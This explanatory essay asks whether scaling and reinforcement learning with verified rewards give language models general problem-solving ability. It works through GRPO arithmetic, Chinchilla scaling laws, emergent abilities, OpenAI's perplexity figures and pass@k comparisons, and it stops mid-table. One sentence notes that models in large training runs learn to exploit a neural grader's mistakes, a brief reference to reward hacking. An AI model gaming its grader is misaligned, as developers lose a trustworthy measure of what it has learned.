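# Can scaling and reinforcement learning make language models general problem-solvers?

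## What is being asked, and how these models are trained

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software generates text by picking one piece, appending it and running the network again. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models all work this way. Their developers have improved them by training larger networks on more text, by using reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results instead of supplying examples to copy), and by letting the trained model use more computation on each problem.

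Language models now pass exams, write software and contribute to mathematical research. Researchers disagree about whether this shows **general problem-solving**, the ability to solve problems unlike those in training without a person supplying the structure of the solution.

New problems can differ from the training problems to varying degrees. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, tests mathematical reasoning at three levels of difference. At the first, a model must apply a known method to a larger case, such as a dodecagon instead of an octagon. At the second, it must combine skills that it learned separately, such as finding common divisors and finding roots. At the third, it must replace the familiar method with a different one, such as a clever counting argument instead of a long enumeration. A model that succeeds at the first level but never at the third has generalised, but not far enough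 to settle the dispute.

### The two claims

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states the optimistic claim most sharply. It argues that a model that learns to reason by copying people's worked solutions can do no better than those solutions, but that a model rewarded only for right answers, however it reaches them, can find ways of reasoning that no person wrote down. DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

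Others extrapolate from such gains. The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024; LLM stands for large language model), cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected further scaling to bring current systems to human level and thought it plausible that they would do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Eggsyntax also mentions two points in the optimists' favour. The first is a proof that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can in principle carry out general reasoning if it writes out intermediate steps. The proof does not establish that training will ever find weights that do this. The second is that sceptics have named things language models would never do, and then seen the next version do them.

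François Chollet, who devised the ARC visual puzzles, held the opposite view in 2024, according to eggsyntax. He thought that language models seem to reason because their training contained so many problems that almost any new one resembles one of them, and that no amount of scaling would enable them to do the work of AI researchers. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reportedly made a related argument in June 2026. As paraphrased by youngju.dev (2026), he argued that a model trained to imitate human text recombines what people already know, and so is unlikely to make real discoveries. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* cites two more sceptics. Yann LeCun thinks that deep learning (training many-layered networks) may suffice but language models will not, and Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with something else.

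Researchers have found that language models build internal models of the world, so Eggsyntax dismisses the claim that they do only shallow statistics. A stronger form of scepticism accepts that the models solve problems but disputes the explanation for their success. This view is hard to refute with examples, because an outsider who sees a model solve a problem seldom knows how similar the training data was to that problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still called the science "far from settled" two months after an OpenAI reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

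### What "imitation" can mean

Sutton objects to the training objective because the model learns by matching human text, so closeness to what people wrote counts as success. This is true of the early part of training but not of reinforcement learning, where a right answer counts as success whether or not any person would have reached it that way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the usual stage of copying worked solutions, but it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it was only partly independent of human examples.

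Another objection is that, whatever its training objective, a model succeeds only on problems that resemble its training data. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, using an artificial task, finding the shortest path on a map, so that they could vary training data, training method and computation separately. The models did well on maps they had not seen before but consistently failed when the problems grew longer. The researchers found that the coverage of the training data set the limit. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not change that limit, and extra computation at the time of use raised scores, but the models still failed on the longer problems. Because the map task is very different from mathematics at large, the result shows that such a limit can exist but leaves open how many models have it.

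Other evidence is mixed. The research group Improbable AI gave models the full syntax of two deliberately obscure programming languages, with examples, and in one of them most models' accuracy on sorting and copying stayed near 0%. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did better. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that training on a benchmark's practice questions gives nearly the same score as training on the test questions themselves. Scores on familiar benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how models will do on unfamiliar problems. The methods Chen and colleagues examined did struggle when the kind of problem, its difficulty or its premises changed.

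The remaining objection is about who deserves credit for a solution. If a researcher divides a problem into steps, writes a program that feeds the steps to a model, runs it a hundred times and publishes the best result, part of the credit belongs to the researcher. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developers. Chollet gives the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. Its programmer had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and coded the solution, so the credit for solving them belongs to the programmer.

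A system can avoid one of these charges and still face the other. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without copying human games, yet in 2019 Chollet knew of no use for it outside board games. eggsyntax recalls that nobody had predicted that models trained mostly on English would translate between languages, and those models were trained purely to imitate text. Showing that a model learned by copying text therefore doesn't prove that it can only copy.

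### Skill, and the acquiring of skill

What counts as success also depends on how one defines intelligence. One tradition defines it by performance. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, condenses many definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turned this into a formal measure for arbitrary machines, in which rewards set the agent's goals.

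Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its priors (what its makers built in), its experience (what it has practised on) and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems have the same priors and experience, the one that ends up more skilful is the more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can also produce it by hand-coding knowledge or training on more data.

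Chollet gives an example of a system that passes one test and fails the other. A lookup table stores situations from a video game, each with a good move, and in a new situation it replays the move from the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data for the game, the table can play to any level of skill, so it succeeds by a performance standard like Minsky's. It fails badly by Chollet's standard, because it needed a dense sample of everything that can happen in the game, and no amount of further data about that game prepares it for another. A benchmark with a fixed, public set of tasks doesn't guard against this approach, since one could pass a published list of games by adding a table for each. Legg and Hutter's standard is harder to meet this way because it requires success in environments that nobody can wholly anticipate.

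Real systems have come close to the table. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play when it beat top players in 2019. It could handle 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public being able to play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet does not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet also concedes that performance is the right measure when one only wants the task done. Someone who needs a theorem proved does not care how much text the prover was trained on. For general problem-solving, the two measures nearly coincide, because nobody can train a model on a dense sample of solutions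 to problems that nobody has solved.

### From text to checked answers

**Pretraining** teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually follows, and the error is the negative logarithm of that probability. The error is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce this error. A **base model** is the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. A **scaling law** is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error or score from its size, data or compute (the amount of computation), which developers use to plan larger training runs. **Algorithmic progress** is a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, achieved through better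 methods.

A base model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It does better on hard problems if it writes intermediate text, called a **chain of thought**, before answering, because each later token can draw on the results already written. At first, users prompted models to do this by showing them worked examples or adding "Let's think step by step". Developers then trained models on reasoning written by people, a practice that DeepSeek says caps performance at the human level.

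**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, or RLVR, trains a model by having it attempt tasks, checking the results with a program, and making successful attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published training recipe. The **verifier** is the program or procedure that decides whether an answer is right. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the verifier checked final answers to mathematical problems against known answers and ran submitted programs against test cases. A smaller rule rewarded the correct layout. DeepSeek did not use neural networks for grading, because models in large training runs learn to exploit a neural grader's mistakes. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

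**Inference compute** is the computation used to run a model after training. It can go toward a longer chain of thought or repeated attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily during training. When DeepSeek sampled many answers to each AIME question and took the most common one, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with no change to the weights. **Pass@k** is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has an independent 25% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so its pass@8 on that problem is about 90%. The user still needs a way to tell which attempt is correct.

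A **scaffold** is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a fixed procedure. ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's puzzles, calls it a harness. A simple scaffold might be a loop that runs the model's code and returns the error messages. A scaffold can also give a model notes from earlier work without changing its weights, but this does not amount to **continual learning**, in which a model lastingly acquires new knowledge and skills during use. Evaluators of scaffolded models often report a **time horizon**, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

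### One update, worked by hand

The arithmetic of RLVR is simple enough to follow on paper, and it bears directly on what the method can teach. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek used again for R1-Zero. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO saves that expense by comparing several attempts at the same question with one another. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives an advantage

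*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The squared deviations add up to 2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625 = 1.5. Dividing by 8 gives a variance of 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its deviation from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one.

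Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update changes the model's weights to make the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable, with a push proportional to 1.73, and those of the six wrong attempts less probable, with a push proportional to 0.58. A cap on the change in each probability and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model keep the update small. If a correct attempt contains a mistake and a recovery, the update reinforces both, because their tokens have the same advantage.

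The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the standard deviation in this form. Other implementations compute it by dividing by one less than the number of attempts, which would give +1.62 and −0.54 in the worked case. The figures in *NGRPO* (2025) for one success in eight, 2.47 and −0.35, fit that convention. The choice matters little. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation is more contentious, because it enlarges them on questions where nearly all attempts agree, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *What Broke & Why*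 (2026) describe. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) omits this division, which would give the two correct attempts +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25.

If all 8 attempts fail, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and every deviation from it. The formula then gives 0/0, which implementations avoid by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in *F-GRPO* (2026). Every attempt's advantage is then exactly 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With R1-Zero's layout reward, eight wrong answers can still earn different rewards if their layouts differ, but the model then learns only about layout. The model also learns nothing from a group in which all 8 attempts succeed. *DAPO* (2025) discards both kinds of group and draws new questions.

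Silent groups are common. In a run with 16 attempts per question, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that nearly 45% of groups contained no success early in training, and about 35% still contained none at the end. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, all 16 attempts will fail 85% of the time, rising to 98% if it solves the problem once in a thousand. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that even when a group on such hard problems does contain a success, the update is noisy because it depends on one or two lucky attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) concludes that methods that discard silent groups favour problems of medium difficulty and may do little at the edge of the model's ability.

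One repair, *NGRPO*, adds an imaginary perfect attempt to each group, so that real failures fall below the mean and the update pushes the model away from them. The model still has to find the right approach by chance. In its basic form, then, RLVR strengthens what the model already does occasionally. But success on easier problems changes the model, which may bring harder problems within reach. Only experiments can show how far this process can go.

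### The questions eggsyntax asked

In the June 2024 essay eggsyntax defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking together with the ability to apply it in novel situations, and noted that language models then did badly at planning problems which people find straightforward. The essay asked:

1. Is there a real limit here, or only the appearance of one?
2. If there is a limit, would scale remove it?
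3. If scale would not, could scaffolding work around it?

The essay's main evidence that the limit was real came from a set of puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Scores rose with model size, but fell to almost zero when researchers disguised the wording. Eggsyntax admitted that the disguise was unfair because some versions were barely readable to a person. Eggsyntax later added a note that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles.

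On scale, the essay reports an argument from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that models may seem to lack an ability when they are only unreliable. A model that makes an error on 5% of steps completes a 15-step task only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). If its error rate falls to 1%, it succeeds 86% of the time without gaining any new kind of ability.

One researcher used scaffolding to get good results on Chollet's puzzles, combining GPT-4o with a Python interpreter. But AutoGPT and BabyAGI, early programs that ran a language model in a loop to pursue a goal, disappointed the people who had expected working agents.

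If the limit is real and neither remedy works, a system that matches people across most mental work is at least one significant breakthrough away. If there is no such limit, Aschenbrenner's extrapolation becomes far more plausible. Eggsyntax began with "I genuinely don't know!" and gave a 65% chance that current designs, with scaffolds, would reach original AI research. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a later summary by the same writer, finds no fundamental limit in the architecture. It gives an 80% chance that language models will match most people at most cognitive tasks, and an 85% chance that they will contribute meaningfully to AI research if progress meets no shortage of data or compute.

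## Scaling laws: what lower prediction error does and does not promise

Aschenbrenner's extrapolation relies on a pattern researchers found by experiment. When developers train larger networks on more text, prediction error falls along a smooth curve, so they can estimate the error of a large training run from the errors of smaller ones.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, fitted the first widely used curves relating prediction error to scale. Error fell as a power law in the number of weights (also called parameters), the amount of text and compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these multiplied the error by a fixed factor. For parameters, that factor was about 0.84, provided the model had enough text. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper advised a developer with ten times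 the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

Two years later, DeepMind overturned that advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but was four times larger and trained on about a fifth as much text. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and to the small size of their models.

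### The formula and a worked case

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the average error per token, the negative logarithm described earlier. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain for an infinitely large network with unlimited text, since the preceding text seldom determines the next token completely. The second and third terms are the error added by having a finite network and finite text, respectively. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, while the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

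The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For Chinchilla, and for a run with ten times as many parameters and tokens, they give:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| *A*/*N*ᵃ | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| *B*/*D*ᵇ | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| *L* | 1.9367 | 1.8138 |

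Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the second run uses a hundred times as much. The reducible part of the error halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12, and the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. Enlarging the network alone could not reduce the error this far, because even an infinitely large network trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have an error of 1.85.

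The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read the data points off one of Hoffmann's charts, refitted the law and got a floor, *E*, of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their constants give errors of 1.97 and 1.89 for the two runs. The original law gave 1.81 for the larger run, which is just below the new floor. *E* is always an extrapolation because nobody can train an infinite model, and here refitting changed it by as much as a hundredfold increase in compute changes the error.

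### Why the curve does not fix the abilities

*L* is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with reasoning. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult deduction, and that a model learns to make that deduction, raising its probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%. The error on each such token falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.00022. A model could therefore have or lack the skill with no visible effect on the curve. Two models with equal error may also have used their capacity differently, one for facts and the other for algebra.

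OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives examples of where forecasting from smaller models worked and where it failed. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on unpublished in-house code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the pass rate on a set of programming problems. But larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

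*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many cases in which larger models had an ability that smaller ones lacked. On a test of short arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller versions would have predicted continued failure. Such jumps encouraged optimists, who expected further scaling to bring more of them, and worried people who wanted warning of dangerous abilities.

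Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in measured ability come from how answers are scored. For example, a ten-token answer might earn credit only if every token is right. If we assume for simplicity that the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, its chance of earning credit is that chance raised to the tenth power, so steady improvement per token can look like a sudden jump in the score.

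| Chance of getting each token right | Average error per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.4% |

For a ten-token answer, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 adds two correct tokens on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But if an answer counts only when every token is right, and token errors are independent, the first improvement adds about three right answers on a test of a hundred questions and the second adds about 32. A chart of whole answers would show a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, even though the model improved gradually.

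Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the sudden jump in performance with model size became a steady rise. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option first. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

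This explains many jumps, but it doesn't make the all-or-nothing measure wrong. One false step invalidates a proof, so someone who asks for a proof cares about the last column of the table. Some thresholds also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted test scores against pretraining error instead of model size. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their error fell below a particular value, and continuous measures showed the same threshold. So whether a benchmark score jumps or rises smoothly is poor evidence of whether a model has begun to reason in a new way.

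### Did pretraining stall around GPT-4.5?

By late 2024 many people doubted that the curves still held in practice. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from that December, lists the reasons. Anthropic had said that a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, would come out later that year, then removed the date from its website. Google had not released a large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier. Bloomberg and The Information reported that the leading companies were disappointed with their recent large training runs. OpenAI's Orion model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

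The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this account of Claude 3.5 Opus. According to its article, which Understanding AI also describes, the model had scaled as expected, but Anthropic preferred to use it privately to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help grade its answers. This made sense because of the difference in price between the two model lines. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet.

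OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5, which came later, because it had chosen to scale up the training that follows pretraining, on a smaller model.

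Transformer attributes the change to temporary limits. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to continue the old pattern of growth. You estimates that this would have occupied at least 200,000, and probably more, of the roughly 500,000 processors OpenAI had at the start of 2025 for about three months. The company also needed those processors to serve customers and run experiments. Meanwhile, researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same amount of compute.

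A modest gain from a much larger run is consistent with the scaling law. If a developer starts from Chinchilla and divides a tenfold increase in compute evenly between parameters and text, Hoffmann's constants predict that prediction error will fall from 1.94 to 1.86. Whether customers notice the difference depends on which abilities come with it.

One way to test the stall claim is with the **Epoch Capabilities Index**, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single number per model. Epoch assumes that each model has one level of capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. It fits all these values together, with expected scores following an S-shaped curve. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks.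 Epoch set the arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The best score on Epoch's index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The score rose about 9 points a year in the first period and 14 in the second, so overall progress did not stall. But Epoch scores finished models, after reinforcement learning and with long chains of thought, so the index cannot show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

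The timing suggests that much of it came from elsewhere. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, at a different time, a plausible cause is that it began large-scale reinforcement learning then.

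### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Outsiders could not examine the pretraining stage by itself until November 2026, when OpenAI released prediction error figures for its base models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes prediction error as a common measure that companies could use to set limits on development.

Log-perplexity is the average error per token, the *L* of the scaling law, and **perplexity** is its exponential. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive correct tokens, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77, and the perplexity is *e* to that power, or 2.15. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

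OpenAI measures prediction error on part of its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the latest models are below 0.8. These values are not comparable with Hoffmann's 1.94, because the text is different and is split into tokens differently.

Most of the recent fall in log-perplexity came in a few months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Even the slower rate overstates the progress made between GPT-4 and early 2026, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, roughly the whole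 drop that the first line gives for 2022 to early 2026.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accordingly finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5 is the exception, with a score close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. The large run behind GPT-4.5 therefore did produce a better predictor of text, contrary to the claim that extra scale had stopped working. The claim is nearly right about something else: for almost three years, the other base models that OpenAI released were hardly better at prediction than GPT-4.

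Opinions differ on why the decline resumed so steeply. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. It could then enlarge its runs quickly with compute it had already acquired. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true. OpenAI gives a similar account, attributing most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI's help with research.

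The way error was measured may have distorted the chart. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage has a total error of 91 over 100 tokens, the average is 0.91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 95 longer tokens and the total error stays at 91, the average rises to 0.96. Such a change could have hidden progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that the held-out dataset is small.

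Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which uses OpenAI's tokenizer, scored 0.819 on the same code, so two companies can compare their models directly when both cooperate. Otherwise, as Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggested, they would have to measure error per byte of text instead of per token.

Prediction error also depends on the choice of dataset. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the things developers adjust. Raising that share may lower the error on code without making the model better at anything else. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining kept improving, but would like to see them plotted against training compute. A chart by date mixes the effects of larger runs and algorithmic progress, so without a plot against compute, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its models followed a scaling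 law.

### From prediction to unfamiliar problems

Falling error on held-out text shows a limited kind of generalisation. The model has not seen the test passages, so it must have learned regularities that carry over to them. But held-out text usually comes from the same kind of source as the training text, and neither *N* nor *D* measures how far a problem lies from that source. Tong and colleagues' map models performed well near their training data, on new maps, but failed further from it, on longer routes.

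Scaling laws don't support the sceptic's case either, because they contain no term for a limit on reasoning. A network that can work out the last line of a calculation will predict that line better than one that guesses. OpenAI argues that better prediction has brought such abilities. It says that GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, and that answers to open mathematical problems became groundbreaking when the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

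These associations come from one company's models, and OpenAI changed much else between them. thezvi accepts the account of the mathematics but questions whether lower perplexity was the cause, since everything was improving at the same time. Pachocki grants that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, and does not say what will appear at 0.70, so the forecast will be hard to prove wrong. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who caution that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

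OpenAI does not know how much of its code is inherently unpredictable, and therefore how low prediction error can go. It expects that as models approach this floor, smaller reductions in error will accompany larger gains in intelligence. If so, a flattening curve would not show that abilities had stopped growing. But this also makes prediction error less useful as a test, because supporters of the argument could read either a steep or a flat curve as progress.

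Over most of the stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, Epoch's index rose by more than 24 points while the base models' prediction of code barely improved. Even allowing for the tokenizer, most of that gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from inference compute. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as a way of eliciting abilities that models already gained in pretraining. Perplexity figures can't be used to test that description, because they would look the same if reinforcement learning had taught the models something new.

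## Repeated attempts: does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, a base model given enough attempts should solve every problem that its RLVR-trained version solves. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with a hundred or more. The researchers concluded that current RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already reach but doesn't teach it new ways to reason.

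### How the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to versions that another group had trained by GRPO. That group rewarded only correct answers, on problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Yue and colleagues also included two trained models with high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For programming, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 problems and the larger DeepCoder-14B, and for visual reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on geometry with diagrams. The starting models in programming and vision had already had further training after pretraining, so those comparisons show the effect of RLVR on models that were not pure base models.

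Estimating pass@k from exactly *k* attempts per problem would give noisy results. The researchers drew a larger number of attempts, *n*, counted the correct ones, *c*, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, there are 70 ways to choose 4 attempts, and 15 of these contain only wrong ones, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Plugging the observed success rate of 25% into the formula for independent attempts would give 68%. That method underestimates pass@*k* on average.

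*n* was 128 for most benchmarks and 1,024 for AIME. Because *n* equalled the largest *k* on each curve, a problem counts as solved at the right-hand end if even one of its *n* attempts succeeded. AIME has 30 problems, so one correct attempt on an otherwise unsolved problem raises the score there by 3.3 percentage points.

On all six mathematical benchmarks, the base models started behind the RL-trained models but overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME but still fell behind. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual reasoning.

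A hypothetical example shows how a model can improve greatly on single attempts but solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. After RLVR, it solves half of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other half. Its pass@k changes from 1 − 0.99ᵏ to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1ᵏ).

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
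|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 50.0% |

The curves cross at 69 attempts. Pass@256 counts a problem solved once in 256 attempts the same as one solved every time, so it shows the loss on half the problems but not the ninetyfold gain in success rate on the other half. Something similar happened on Minerva, where RLVR increased both the number of problems the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved.

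Yue and colleagues also trained this model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

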